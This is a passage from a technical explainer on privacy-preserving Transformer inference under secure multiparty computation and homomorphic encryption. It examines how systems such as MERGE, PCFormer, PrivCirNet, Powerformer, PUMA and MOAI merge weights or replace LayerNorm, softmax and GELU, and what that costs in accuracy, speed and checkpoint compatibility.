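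sᵢ = W₂W₁mᵢ + b₂ + hᵢ

nᵢ = Γsᵢ + β

uᵢ = W₃nᵢ + b₃

and passes uᵢ to the activation function. The hᵢ in the first line is the residual connection, which adds the layer's input back to its output. The servers may mix the tokens before applying W₁ because mixing works across tokens and W₁ works within each token's vector, so the order makes no difference. Liang and colleagues prove this in an appendix.

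Substituting each line into the next gives

uᵢ = (W₃ΓW₂W₁)mᵢ + (W₃Γ)hᵢ + k,

where k collects the biases and shifts. The provider knows both bracketed matrices before any query arrives. Liang and colleagues print a shorter version with one matrix:

uᵢ = W₃Γ(W₂W₁ + I)mᵢ + k,

where I stands for the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged.

GPT-2 base uses vectors of 768 numbers, which the feed-forward block widens to 3,072. In each layer, the value and output matrices have 0.59 million weights each and the first feed-forward matrix has 2.36 million, for a total of 3.54 million. Merging these three matrices into one reduces that to 2.36 million. Removing the query and key matrices eliminates another 1.18 million. Together, these changes shrink the layer's matrices from 7.08 million weights to 4.72 million, not counting the constant attention weights.

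The merging stops at the activation function. Liang and colleagues considered joining each layer's last matrix to the next layer's merged matrix, which would have required simplifying the LayerNorm between them. The resulting 3,072 × 3,072 matrix would have 9.44 million weights, compared with 4.72 million in total for the two separate matrices. They also found that the model trained much worse without that LayerNorm.

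### Is the merged layer equivalent to the original?

Constant attention and the simplified LayerNorm already change what the model computes. The printed formula changes it further because it applies the residual connection to the mixture mᵢ instead of the token's own vector hᵢ. Suppose two tokens have the one-number vectors 2 and 6, the second token's attention weights are both one half, and every matrix equals 1. The mixture for the second token is 4. The simplified layer gives 4 + 6 = 10, but the printed formula gives (1 + 1) × 4 = 8.

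The printed formula also treats the twelve attention heads as one, although each head has its own attention matrix and so mixes tokens differently. An exact merge would need a separate 768 × 3,072 matrix for each head, for a total of 28.3 million weights per layer, eight times as many as before merging. The proof in the appendix does not solve this problem because it covers only the order of multiplication for a single mixture of tokens.

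A third discrepancy is that the printed formula omits the original layer's second residual connection, which adds nᵢ to the output of the feed-forward block. Restoring it would undo much of the benefit, because nᵢ is one of the intermediate vectors that the merge skips.

With one shared attention matrix, a provider could keep both residual connections by merging only the value and output matrices. That would leave 2.95 million weights and save half as much as the published version does. The published equations also put LayerNorm after attention and after the feed-forward block, as BERT does. GPT-2 puts it before them, so an engineer could not apply the equations to GPT-2 without changing them.

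The released code may differ from the paper. The example training settings in the README on Zi Liang's GitHub account (liangzid) turn off softmax and simplify LayerNorm. They also set an option called "no_res" to 0, which suggests that the trained model kept its residual connections. Another setting turns on a quadratic activation function, which the paper does not describe as part of the merge module. The README does not explain how the code merges the matrices.

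### What constant attention removes

In an ordinary Transformer, the word "it" can draw on the noun it refers to, wherever that noun appears. With constant attention, the seventh token always applies the same set of weights to the first seven positions, whatever words they contain. The output still varies with the text because the values depend on the words, but the model can no longer give a word more weight because it is relevant. It can learn fixed patterns, such as giving the most weight to the previous token.

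Constant attention also ties the model to a maximum length. At 128 tokens, twelve heads need about 197,000 attention weights per layer. At GPT-2's full length of 1,024 tokens, they would need 12.6 million, more than all the original layer's matrices contain. About half of those 12.6 million would be zero, because a token can't attend to later ones.

A provider can't recover the original checkpoint from the merged one, because many different pairs of matrices have the same product, and the average attention matrix does not determine the query and key matrices that produced it. Retraining then changes the merged weights further. The provider can keep the old file, but improvements to one model do not carry over to the other. For example, a small add-on trained for the original's query or value matrix can't be used in the merged model, which lacks that matrix.

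### Where MERGE's savings come from

Liang and colleagues timed GPT-2 at a sequence length of 128 on two graphics processors with a 10-gigabit link. "Everything else" in the table is the total minus the other three times, and covers activation functions, normalisation and token picking.

| Version | Embedding | Linear | Softmax | Everything else | Total time | Total traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
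| Original | 321.4 s | 251.9 s | 454.6 s | 300.3 s | 1,328.3 s | 322.5 GB |
| Merge module only | 320.8 s | 251.0 s | 0 s | 175.6 s | 747.5 s | 281.9 GB |
| Merge module and embedding resending | 5.2 s | 157.5 s | 0 s | 8.7 s | 171.4 s | 121.8 GB |

On its own, the merge module nearly halves the total time, but almost none of that saving comes from the merged matrices, since linear time falls by less than one second. Removing softmax saves 455 seconds, and another 125 come from "everything else", perhaps because of the simpler normalisation. If the timed model also used the README's quadratic activation, that would explain part of the 125 seconds.

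Traffic shows the opposite pattern. Removing softmax hardly reduces it, since softmax accounted for only 1.6 GB in the original, but traffic for linear layers falls from 159.4 to 119.9 GB, or 25%. This is close to the 23% reduction in GPT-2's linear weights, counting the final layer that scores the vocabulary. The merge therefore reduces traffic roughly in proportion to the weights it removes, but on a fast link this does not shorten the run.

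Linear time drops to 157.5 seconds only when the merge module is combined with embedding resending, in which MERGE feeds the hidden state back in as the next input. Total time is then 7.75 times lower than the original. For T5, which reads text with an encoder and generates it with a decoder, the merge module cuts total time from 1,569 to 693 seconds, and adding embedding resending cuts it to 144 seconds. Liang and colleagues suggest that T5 gains more because each decoder layer has an extra attention step.

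MERGE's speedup over the original GPT-2 grows to 26.5 times at a length of 512 tokens, but the baseline may be unusually slow. In the theoretical comparison by Liang and colleagues, the work in the original model's linear layers grows with the square of the text length, while MERGE's grows in proportion to the length. Linear layers handle each token separately, so quadratic growth implies that the original reprocesses all earlier tokens whenever it generates a new one. Ordinary serving software avoids this by storing the earlier tokens' keys and values. A secure system might get some of the same saving by storing secret shares of them, without changing the model.

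The largest GPT-2 tested had 391 million weights because CrypTen did not support multiple GPUs. Liang and colleagues estimate, but did not measure, a speedup of at least 5.2 times for a model with 20 billion weights at a sequence length of 128.

### How the merged model writes

The same three datasets that tested embedding resending give the following scores. Higher is better for both measures.

| Task | Measure | Original GPT-2 | Merge module only | Full MERGE |
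|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiWoz | BERTScore | 0.924 | 0.927 | 0.898 |
| MultiWoz | chrF++ | 43.3 | 47.7 | 36.7 |
| CommonGen | BERTScore | 0.934 | 0.908 | 0.882 |
| CommonGen | chrF++ | 27.7 | 21.0 | 16.1 |
| DailyDialog | BERTScore | 0.840 | 0.834 | 0.821 |
| DailyDialog | chrF++ | 11.5 | 14.9 | 7.8 |

With the merge module alone, the model beats the original on all six measures for MultiWoz and on five of six for DailyDialog. Extra training is a more likely explanation than constant attention, because the changed model starts from an already fine-tuned GPT-2 and trains for up to 50,000 more steps. A version of MPCFormer that replaces the exponential in softmax with ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero, also had extra training, and it scored even higher on MultiWoz, with a chrF++ of 48.8. The original is therefore a weak baseline, and matching its scores does not show that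 constant attention is harmless.

The merge module does worse than the original on every CommonGen measure, probably because constant attention makes it harder to keep track of the required words.

Full MERGE, the model with the 7.75-fold speedup, combines the two changes and performs worse than either alone on most measures. On MultiWoz, each change alone beats the original model on most measures, but full MERGE scores below the original on all six. On CommonGen, the NIST score drops from the original's 3.78 to 0.66.

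### PCFormer: merging only part of a layer

*PCFormer* (Zeng, Pang and colleagues, 2026) keeps softmax and GELU for the parts of the data that seem to need them and passes the rest through a single linear path. Its two-party system uses HE for linear layers and secret sharing for the other functions. The server holds its weights unencrypted, so it can combine matrices in advance.

In the feed-forward block, the split is between channels, the 3,072 numbers in BERT-base's widened vector. Selected channels go through GELU as usual. For the others, the two matrices on either side of GELU become one:

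FFN(x) = W₂ˢ·GELU(W₁ˢx) + W_co·x,

where the superscript s marks the rows and columns that belong to selected channels, and W_co is the merged matrix. If half the channels bypassed GELU, the system would evaluate half as many GELUs, and the block would have 2.95 million weights instead of 4.72 million.

Zeng and colleagues train W_co to find a better linear substitute than the product of the old matrices. Using that product would amount to deleting GELU, which is accurate only for channels with large positive inputs, where GELU's output nearly equals its input. At −3, GELU returns about −0.004, but deleting it would pass on −3.

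In attention, the split is between tokens. Selected tokens attend to one another with ordinary softmax, and each remaining token is multiplied by a trained matrix. Selecting half the tokens cuts the number of attention scores to a quarter. The remaining tokens neither receive information from other tokens in that layer nor supply it, as they could in ordinary attention.

Training has three phases:

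1. Zeng and colleagues add a bypass matrix and a set of adjustable gates to every attention and feed-forward block. Each gate controls how much of a token or channel takes the ordinary path.
2. They train the weights, bypasses and gates together. The gates produce values between 0 and 1, and the output is a weighted blend of the two paths. The loss is the usual prediction error plus λ_tok times the total of the token gates and λ_chn times the total of the channel gates, so the model pays a penalty for every use of softmax or GELU.
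3. They round every gate to 0 or 1, keep the trained bypass for the zeros, and fix the structure.

In their tests, accuracy stayed stable while both λ values were below 0.05 but dropped markedly at higher values. Accuracy was more sensitive to removing tokens than to removing channels.

With a fixed structure, the system spends no time choosing tokens during a query. But the token gates must therefore select positions, because nobody knows at training time which words a future user will send. If the gates bypass position 20 in some layer, the word there can't take part in attention in that layer, however important it is.

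The advertised 1.9-fold speedup is for BERT-large, compared with CipherPrune, a system that removes unimportant tokens while the model runs. The gain is smaller for smaller models.

| Model | CipherPrune | PCFormer | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-medium | 50.7 s, 7.8 GB | 40.5 s, 5.9 GB | 1.3 times |
| BERT-base | 104.9 s, 12.1 GB | 62.2 s, 7.1 GB | 1.7 times |
| BERT-large | 210.9 s, 25.3 GB | 110.6 s, 13.2 GB | 1.9 times |

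PCFormer scores 0.03 to 0.11 percentage points higher than CipherPrune on four language-understanding tests with BERT-base. Zeng and colleagues describe this as no loss of accuracy, but they compare PCFormer only with CipherPrune and Bolt, which also drop tokens, and give no score for an unmodified BERT.

Some of the timings also leave out the time spent on the bypass because it runs in parallel. In a separate test on one linear layer with a ReLU activation, time falls from 774 to 257 milliseconds, a threefold speedup. The 257 milliseconds exclude 90 milliseconds of work on the bypass. A server with no idle processors could not do that work in parallel, and adding it to the total would reduce the speedup to 2.2 times.

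PCFormer's weights can't be converted back either, because the bypass matrix does not contain the separate matrices it replaced, and training adjusted it independently of their product. The gates and weights are trained for a particular task, so a provider with several tasks may also need several structures. Attention still depends on content, but only among the selected tokens.

### PrivCirNet: weights in a repeating pattern

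Xu, Wu and colleagues, in *PrivCirNet* (2024), do not need to remove any operation between the matrices. They divide each weight matrix into square blocks and make each block circulant, which means that every row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last number wrapping around to the front. Here is a circulant block multiplied by a vector:

| Row of the block | Product with (1, 0, 2, 0) |
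|---|---|
| 1, 4, 3, 2 | 1 + 6 = 7 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 2 + 8 = 10 |
| 3, 2, 1, 4 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4 + 4 = 8 |

The first column, (1, 2, 3, 4), determines all sixteen weights. The pattern suits HE because the same product can be written as a multiplication of two polynomials. Use the first column and the input vector as coefficients:

(1 + 2t + 3t² + 4t³)(1 + 2t²) = 1 + 2t + 5t² + 8t³ + 6t⁴ + 8t⁵.

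Wrapping around means treating t⁴ as 1, so the last two terms are added to the first two. The result is 7 + 10t + 5t² + 8t³, whose coefficients are the four answers in the table. In the HE scheme that Xu and colleagues use, a ciphertext holds a polynomial, so one encrypted multiplication can process the whole block. An ordinary block would also require rotations, which usually take about ten times as long as a multiplication.

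PrivCirNet packs a layer's many blocks together so that it can process several at once. For 512 tokens and a 768 × 3,072 matrix, the size of BERT-base's first feed-forward matrix, Bolt needs 147,456 multiplications and 528 rotations. PrivCirNet with 8 × 8 circulant blocks needs 18,432 multiplications and 48 rotations. Both methods use 240 ciphertexts, so the change reduces computation but not traffic.

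To convert a trained matrix, a provider could average the weights that must become equal. For example, the circulant pattern requires the two numbers on each diagonal of a 2 × 2 matrix to match, so rows (5, 1) and (3, 9) become (7, 2) and (2, 7). Xu and colleagues use a weighted average that gives more influence to weights with a larger effect on the model's error. They then use an optimiser to choose a block size for each layer that minimises the estimated damage within a time limit. Training then starts from the averaged weights.

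Accuracy and speed depend on which layers are changed. In a test on MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, 32 layers were divided into four groups, and 16 × 16 blocks were used in three of them. Changing all but the last group reduced accuracy from 66.1% to 64.5% and time from 42 to 25 seconds. Changing all but the first group reduced accuracy to 62.2% and time to 16 seconds.

Transformers benefit less than other networks. At equal accuracy on a set of small images, PrivCirNet is 5.0 times as fast as Bolt for ResNet-18, an image classifier without attention, but only 1.3 times as fast for a Vision Transformer, a Transformer for images. One reason is that the attention products have no weights to restructure. Xu and colleagues tested only image models, so the effect on language models is unknown.

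The circulant pattern can make an otherwise exact merge inexact. Folding a BatchNorm with scales 1 and 3 into the matrix with rows (7, 2) and (2, 7) gives a matrix with rows (7, 2) and (6, 21), which is no longer circulant. Xu and colleagues average the scales within each block to preserve the pattern, so the folded layer's output differs slightly from that of the original layers.

Averaging also discards the information needed to restore the old checkpoint. For example, a matrix with rows (10, 0) and (4, 4) gives the same circulant matrix as one with rows (5, 1) and (3, 9). Using 8 × 8 blocks reduces a matrix from 2.36 million independent weights to about 295,000.

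With circulant matrices, the weights can no longer all be set separately. Attention still depends on content, and the layers keep their usual order and dimensions. A provider could therefore write out each circulant matrix in full and load it into ordinary Transformer software. The plaintext and secure versions would then match closely, but only if the provider also switched to the new model in plaintext and accepted its answers. MERGE and PCFormer would require new model code in addition to this switch.

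## What happens when LayerNorm is replaced or simplified?

MERGE simplifies one LayerNorm in each layer so that it can merge the matrices on either side. Other designs change LayerNorm to avoid its slow division by a number that depends on the hidden input. Dividing by a fixed number would be faster, but the weights in a published checkpoint were trained with the original division.

### What LayerNorm computes

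For a token's vector x of n numbers, LayerNorm returns

yᵢ = γᵢ·(xᵢ − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + βᵢ,

where μ = (1/n)·Σxᵢ is the mean and σ² = (1/n)·Σ(xᵢ − μ)² is the variance. Training sets the scales γᵢ and shifts βᵢ. The small constant ε prevents division by zero.

If every γ is 1, every β is 0 and ε is small enough to ignore, LayerNorm turns the vector (1, 1, 5, 5) into (−1, −1, 1, 1) by subtracting the mean, 3, and dividing by the standard deviation, 2. It gives the same result for (10, 10, 50, 50). LayerNorm removes a vector's overall size and keeps its pattern, so the next layer always receives numbers of a predictable size.

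The PUMA paper (Dong et al.) gives the LayerNorm formula without ε and without dividing the sum of squares by n. Leaving out ε is harmless, since BERT's value of 10⁻¹² rounds to zero in PUMA's number format. But leaving out the division by n would make every normalised number about 28 times too small in BERT-base, where n is 768. PUMA's scores nearly match those of the plaintext model, so the missing division is probably an error in the paper and not in the software.

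### The inverse square root of a hidden number

The mean needs only additions and a multiplication by the public constant 1/n, and the variance adds one round of squaring. The slow part is 1/√σ². Secure systems have to build it from multiplications, for example with Newton's method, which starts from a guess y and repeatedly replaces it with

y·(3 − σ²y²)/2.

For a variance of 4, the inverse square root is 0.5. Starting from a guess of 0.4, Newton's method gives 0.472, then 0.4977, then 0.49998. Each step takes three multiplications, at least two of which must be done in sequence, so it needs at least two rounds under MPC or two levels of depth under HE.

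Most of the difficulty is in choosing the starting guess. For a variance of 100, the same guess of 0.4 becomes −2.6 after one step and about 875 after two, although the right answer is 0.1. Since the variance is hidden from the servers, a fixed guess has to be small enough for the largest possible variance. It is then much too small for the smallest variance, and each step can raise it by no more than half. If the largest variance is 10,000 times the smallest, the method may need twelve steps to come within 15% of the right answer, but two are enough if the ratio is only 4.

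The inverse square root in LayerNorm does not affect MPC and HE equally. BERT-base applies LayerNorm 25 times, including once to its embeddings, and each application needs one inverse square root per token. A 512-token input therefore needs 12,800 inverse square roots, while softmax needs about 38 million exponentials. Under MPC, LayerNorm requires little communication compared with softmax, though it still adds rounds. Under HE, the servers can process many tokens at once, but this does not shorten the chain of multiplications.

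### Why BatchNorm is cheap and why it doesn't fit

During training, BatchNorm measures the mean mᵢ and variance vᵢ of each position in the vector across many examples. At inference these are constants, so

γᵢ·(xᵢ − mᵢ)/√(vᵢ + ε) + βᵢ = sᵢxᵢ + tᵢ,

where sᵢ = γᵢ/√(vᵢ + ε) and tᵢ = βᵢ − sᵢmᵢ. The provider computes s and t before any query arrives.

Suppose the training data consists of two token vectors, (1, 1, 5, 5) and (5, 5, 9, 9). The first position has a mean of 3 and a variance of 4, so its scale is 0.5 and its shift is −1.5. The last position has the same variance and scale, but its mean is 7, so its shift is −3.5. The table compares the two kinds of normalisation on these vectors and a new one.

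| Token vector | LayerNorm | BatchNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 5, 5) | (−1, −1, 1, 1) | (−1, −1, −1, −1) |
| (5, 5, 9, 9) | (−1, −1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| (10, 10, 50, 50), not in training | (−1, −1, 1, 1) | (3.5, 3.5, 21.5, 21.5) |

On the training vectors, LayerNorm keeps the pattern within each token and removes the difference between the tokens. BatchNorm removes the pattern and keeps the difference, so weights trained to respond to the pattern would no longer receive it. BatchNorm also can't adjust its scale for an unusually large input like the new vector, so the next layer receives numbers far outside the range it was trained on.

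A checkpoint trained with LayerNorm lacks the means and variances that BatchNorm needs at inference, because LayerNorm stores only its scale γ and shift β. To switch, an engineer would first have to run the original model over a dataset and record those statistics. Even then, the later weights would receive inputs normalized differently from those they were trained on.

In BERT, the saving is also slightly smaller than the formula implies, because the normalised vector goes both to the next weight matrix and to a residual connection. The provider can fold the scale into the matrix, but the servers still have to apply it on the residual path.

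### PUMA's BatchNorm test

Dong and colleagues say MPCFormer's timings rely on this substitution, so they tested it. Because they could not load a trained model into MPCFormer, they made the swap in a plaintext BERT-base and scored it on CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if English sentences are grammatically acceptable. Scores are Matthews correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 for chance.

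| Version of BERT-base | CoLA score |
|---|---|
| Plaintext, with LayerNorm | 0.616 |
| Plaintext, with BatchNorm | −0.020 |
| PUMA, with secure LayerNorm | 0.613 |

With BatchNorm, the model's score fell from 0.616 to −0.020, which is no better than chance. Both runs were in plaintext, so encryption did not cause the drop. The test is good evidence that a provider can't put BatchNorm into a published BERT and keep the old weights.

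This experiment is much weaker evidence about a model that has been retrained. Dong and colleagues describe it in a footnote that does not mention retraining or explain where BatchNorm's means and variances came from. If they left these at the usual software defaults of 0 and 1, BatchNorm would have done almost no normalising, and the test would show the effect of removing LayerNorm without retraining. Well-chosen statistics might have given a better score, although the table above suggests that they would not have restored the model's performance.

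In MPCFormer, Li, Shao and colleagues replaced GELU and softmax with quadratics. Trained on CoLA without distillation, the resulting model scored 0. With distillation, it scored 0.526, compared with 0.578 for their original BERT-base. A near-zero score before distillation therefore does not predict the score afterwards. Nobody in this exchange tested a distilled BERT with BatchNorm, so it remains unknown whether distillation could recover the performance lost in that swap.

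### Did MPCFormer time one model and score another?

MPCFormer's published accuracy appears to have come from a model with LayerNorm, although the footnote could suggest that the model used BatchNorm. Li, Shao and colleagues list only GELU and softmax as replaced, and the paper mentions neither LayerNorm nor BatchNorm. They trained and scored their models with Hugging Face software, whose BERT uses LayerNorm, and used CrypTen to measure the time breakdown. They write that the original and changed models "only differ by functions" and share the same architecture.

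The accuracy figures therefore almost certainly come from models with LayerNorm. If Dong and colleagues are right about the timing code, the timings come from a network with BatchNorm, so no single model achieved both the published speed and the published accuracy. That would be a fault in the benchmark, but a different one from poor accuracy, and the score of −0.020 is not evidence of the mismatch.

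The effect on MPCFormer's speed was probably small on the fast network that Li, Shao and colleagues used. By a rough count, each party would send about 0.24 GB of masked numbers for all 25 LayerNorms on a 512-token input, not counting the inverse square roots. Softmax alone accounted for 50.3 GB of communication in the original model. The missing rounds could matter more over a long distance. If an inverse square root took 20 rounds, the 25 LayerNorms would add 500 rounds, or at least 17 seconds on a link with a 70-millisecond round trip. The quadratic version of MPCFormer would be affected most, since it already avoids most of the other rounds.

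Replacing LayerNorm with BatchNorm also favours MPCFormer in PUMA's speed comparison. Dong and colleagues re-ran MPCFormer, presumably with BatchNorm, while PUMA computed the real LayerNorm and was still faster.

### Fixed scales that come with retraining

THE-X, a 2022 system based on homomorphic encryption, replaces LayerNorm with a linear layer trained by distillation to imitate it. The linear layer does not compute a mean or variance for each input, so removing it entirely would save little more computation.

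Distillation has a limited effect here because no linear function behaves like LayerNorm when vectors vary in size. In the table above, the first position takes the values 1, 5 and 10, and LayerNorm turns all three into −1. The only straight line through those points is flat, so it gives the same output for every input. The approximation works better if most of a model's vectors have similar variances. *Powerformer* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2025) reports that THE-X lost 1.71% in accuracy even on BERT-Tiny, which has only two layers. In a larger model, errors can build up over more layers.

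Powerformer is a later HE system with a compromise that Park and colleagues call Batch Layer Normalization. Despite the name, it is not ordinary BatchNorm. It still subtracts each token's own mean and fixes only the denominator:

yᵢ = γᵢ·(xᵢ − μ)/(l·R) + βᵢ.

During training, the denominator is based on the largest standard deviation in the batch. At inference it is a constant R, multiplied by an extra scaling parameter l. The largest standard deviation among the three vectors in the table is 20, so with l equal to 1, the first two vectors both become (−0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and the third becomes (−1, −1, 1, 1). Unlike BatchNorm, this keeps the pattern within each token, but it also keeps the differences in size between tokens.

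Park and colleagues chose the maximum because a large denominator keeps numbers from growing as they pass through the layers. Even so, training was difficult. In some runs the model predicted well while its loss became unstable or diverged, because a few badly normalised numbers grew so large that they dominated the loss. Park and colleagues call this feature explosion, and they use three remedies:

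- The parameter l enlarges the denominator slightly, which reduces the influence of outliers as residual connections add them up.
- Distillation happens in one stage instead of two, so the model has to match the original's inner representations and its final answers at the same time.
- An extra loss term penalises large numbers immediately after the division, before γ and β can hide them.

*Powerformer* reports no loss of accuracy on BERT-base with both softmax and LayerNorm replaced. This is better than THE-X's result and shows that a Transformer can learn to work without a fresh division for every token. The result may not carry over to larger models. *CGF-Softmax* (2026), a paper on attention under HE, notes that researchers have mostly tested Powerformer and similar replacements on small models such as BERT, on tasks with only two or three possible answers.

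Powerformer fails the checkpoint test, although less drastically than MERGE. The new model still uses γ and β, and its matrices have the same shapes as the original's. But every weight has to be retrained for the fixed denominator, so the provider ends up with a second set of weights. An engineer could write a plaintext version with few changes to the model code, but it would give the retrained model's answers.

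### Training the variance to stay in range

It is also possible to keep the division and make it easier to approximate. *Converting Transformers to Polynomial Form for Secure Inference Over Homomorphic Encryption* (2023) does this in three stages:

1. It changes the Transformer into a form that polynomials can eventually represent, and trains that model from scratch.
2. It continues training with two penalties added to the usual loss. One narrows the range of inputs to the activation functions, including those in attention, and the other does the same for LayerNorm. The total is a·L_range + b·L_variance + L_original, where a and b set the strength of the penalties.
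3. It replaces each remaining non-polynomial function with a polynomial that is accurate over the narrower range.

The penalty on LayerNorm addresses the problem with the starting guess. If training reduces the ratio between the largest and smallest variance from 10,000 to 4, Newton's method needs about ten fewer steps, which saves at least 20 levels of depth. A polynomial fitted directly to the inverse square root also benefits, because a shorter interval needs a lower degree.

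The resulting model still divides each token by roughly its own standard deviation, so it behaves more like a standard Transformer than a model with a fixed scale does, but it is no more compatible with one. Training from scratch means not using an existing checkpoint even as a starting point, and for a large language model this costs much more than distillation. At inference, a user's text could also produce a variance outside the range seen in training, where the polynomial may be very inaccurate, and a server that sees only ciphertexts would not detect the error.

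### Removing normalisation altogether

*MOAI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2025 design by Jha and Reagen that has no LayerNorm. The design combines HE with MPC and uses ReLU as its activation function. Without normalisation, there is no mean, variance or inverse square root to compute, and no constant to choose.

A provider can't get the same effect by deleting LayerNorm from a trained model. With residual connections, the numbers tend to grow from layer to layer, and LayerNorm repeatedly brings them back to a standard size. If each of twelve layers doubled them, they would end up 4,096 times as large. A model without LayerNorm has to learn weights that prevent this growth.

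The choice of activation function matters more in such a model. Doubling the input to ReLU doubles its output. But GELU turns −1 into about −0.16 and −2 into about −0.05, so changing the size of a vector also changes the pattern of the output. LayerNorm normally hides this difference between the two functions by keeping vector sizes steady.

Removing LayerNorm fails the checkpoint and code tests, and a script cannot fix these failures. It best suits a provider who already plans to train a new model for secure use.

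### Computing the real LayerNorm under MPC

PUMA leaves the function as it is and looks for a cheaper way to compute it. Its three servers hold shares of the token's vector and of γ and β, and Dong and colleagues use four steps:

1. The servers compute the mean locally, subtract it from every number, square the differences and add up the squares.
2. They run a protocol that returns shares of the inverse square root directly.
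3. They multiply every difference by that one number.
4. They multiply the results by γ and add β.

CrypTen computes a square root, then its reciprocal, and then multiplies. PUMA computes the inverse square root directly, which takes about as much work as the square root alone, so it avoids the separate reciprocal. PUMA also does this only once per token and reuses the result for all 768 numbers in BERT-base, just as it reuses the reciprocal in softmax.

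PUMA computes LayerNorm up to rounding and a small approximation error. It uses the original γ and β and requires no retraining, so this part of PUMA passes all four compatibility tests. The CoLA score of 0.613, which also includes the errors from PUMA's GELU and softmax approximations, supports this.

### Computing it under HE

Multiplicative depth makes LayerNorm harder to compute under homomorphic encryption (HE), but recent systems do so too. MOAI (Zhang et al.), built to run unmodified Transformers, uses Goldschmidt's 1964 iterative method to find LayerNorm's inverse square root.

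Secure inference methods that compute LayerNorm have to keep the variance within a workable range. NEXUS avoids some divisions by working with n·xᵢ − S, where S is the sum of the vector. This is algebraically equivalent to LayerNorm, but the input to the inverse square root becomes n³ times the variance, and n³ is about 453 million for BERT-base. Zhang and colleagues say that this exceeds the range NEXUS supports, so it can't compute LayerNorm for that model. MOAI divides by n² after attention and by n³ after the feed-forward block, then corrects the final scale to match. This keeps the intermediate numbers small enough to handle and, in exact arithmetic, leaves the output unchanged.

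MOAI also arranges the data so that adding up a vector requires no rotations. NEXUS and THOR, another HE system that leaves the model unchanged, store many of a token's numbers in one ciphertext and have to rotate it repeatedly to add them. MOAI puts each of a token's 768 numbers in a separate ciphertext, alongside the numbers at the same position in other tokens, so the server can add the ciphertexts directly. In a separate test on an Nvidia A100 chip, one LayerNorm took 0.0039 seconds with MOAI, compared with 0.34 for NEXUS and 0.59 for THOR. These times are averages over a full batch. A MOAI ciphertext has room for 256 inputs of 128 tokens, so a single input would leave most of it empty.

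The arithmetic is now so fast that it is hard to see which steps take the most time. The next table breaks down MOAI's time for BERT-base on an H200, a newer Nvidia chip. The times cover all twelve layers and are averaged over 256 inputs.

| Operation | Levels used each time | Time per input |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | 20 | 0.1 s |
| Softmax | 10 | 0.7 s |
| GELU | 7 | 1.4 s |
| Products with weight matrices | 1 | 25.8 s |
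| Products of two encrypted matrices | 1 | 8.8 s |
| Bootstrapping | none | 104.5 s |

LayerNorm itself takes less than a thousandth of MOAI's total running time. But it uses 20 of the 21 available levels, so MOAI has to bootstrap immediately before and after every LayerNorm. These four bootstraps per layer take 74% of the running time, so replacing LayerNorm could save much more time than LayerNorm itself takes.

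Zhang and colleagues also ran Powerformer's modified model with MOAI's methods. On an A100, bootstrapping took 227.8 seconds with the standard model and 102.5 seconds with Powerformer's. The normalisation step fell from 0.3 seconds to 0.008. Replacing LayerNorm probably accounts for much of the 125 seconds saved, but the comparison can't isolate its effect, because Powerformer also replaces softmax and the two runs used different encryption settings.

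This approach takes longer to run, but the provider keeps the original model. On SST-2, a test of whether film reviews are positive, the encrypted BERT gave a different answer from the plaintext version for 4 of 1,822 sentences. On RTE, a test of whether one text follows from another, it differed on 42 of about 3,000 pairs.

Newer language models ease the problem only slightly. LLaMA-3-8B, an open model from Meta, uses RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without first subtracting the mean. The subtraction already took little computation. The inverse square root remains, and in MOAI's version of LLaMA it still uses 19 levels, with a bootstrap before and after it.

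## Why are softmax and activation functions replaced, and what else must change with them?

MPCFormer replaces softmax and GELU with quadratics to avoid most of their slow calculations. Softmax needs an exponential for every pair of tokens in every attention head, and GELU runs on every number in the widened feed-forward vector. LayerNorm, by comparison, needs only one slow calculation per token. After replacing the two functions, the provider has to retrain the weights and rewrite part of the attention code.

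### Why the original functions are slow

A secure exponential takes a chain of multiplications. One common approximation is

exp(x) ≈ (1 + x/64)⁶⁴,

which needs six squarings in a row. For x = −1 it gives 0.365, close to the exact 0.368. For x = −200 it gives about 9 × 10²⁰, although the right answer is practically zero. *SecMoE* (2026) describes how BumbleBee, a two-party system, deals with this: it compares every input with −13 and returns zero for anything lower.

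Large positive inputs can cause overflow. The exponential of 50 is about 5 × 10²¹, which is more than a 64-bit integer can hold. The servers therefore subtract the largest score from every score first, and finding the largest takes many rounds of comparisons. For 512 scores, the sum of the exponentials can then be anywhere from 1 to 512, so the division needs an iterative method that works over that whole range.

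A quadratic avoids all of these steps except the division. Squaring a score takes one multiplication, and the servers can square all the scores in the same round. Squares also grow slowly enough (50² is only 2,500) that the servers don't need to find the maximum.

### How far the quadratics are from the originals

Li, Shao and colleagues use these two substitutes in MPCFormer:

GELU(x) → 0.125x² + 0.25x + 0.5

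softmax(x)ᵢ → (xᵢ + c)² / Σⱼ(xⱼ + c)²

They took the first from earlier work on image classifiers, where it stood in for ReLU.

| Input | −10 | −4 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.16 | 0.00 | 1.95 | 4.00 | 10.00 |
| Quadratic | 10.50 | 1.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 3.50 | 15.50 |

The quadratic never falls below 0.375, so it can't bring a channel's output close to zero as GELU does. It also gives the same output for −4 as for 2. Its slope keeps rising with the input, which can make training unstable in a deep network.

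The next table compares softmax with the quadratic substitute (c = 5) on four scores. It also includes an older substitute that MPCFormer supports, which replaces the exponential with ReLU.

| Score | Softmax | ReLU substitute | Quadratic substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 86.5% | 66.7% | 49.4% |
| 2 | 11.7% | 33.3% | 29.9% |
| 0 | 1.6% | 0% | 15.2% |
| −2 | 0.2% | 0% | 5.5% |

Softmax concentrates weight on the best match, while the quadratic spreads weight much more evenly. With softmax, a token that scores two points higher than another always gets about 7.4 times its weight. With the quadratic, the top token gets only 1.7 times the weight of the second.

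*CGF-Softmax* lists other properties of softmax that such substitutes lose. Adding 10 to every score leaves softmax unchanged but cuts the largest quadratic weight from 49% to 35%. The quadratic can also reverse the order of the scores, because the weight rises again as scores fall below −5, so a score of −12 gets the same weight as a score of 2.

### Why the attention mask stops working

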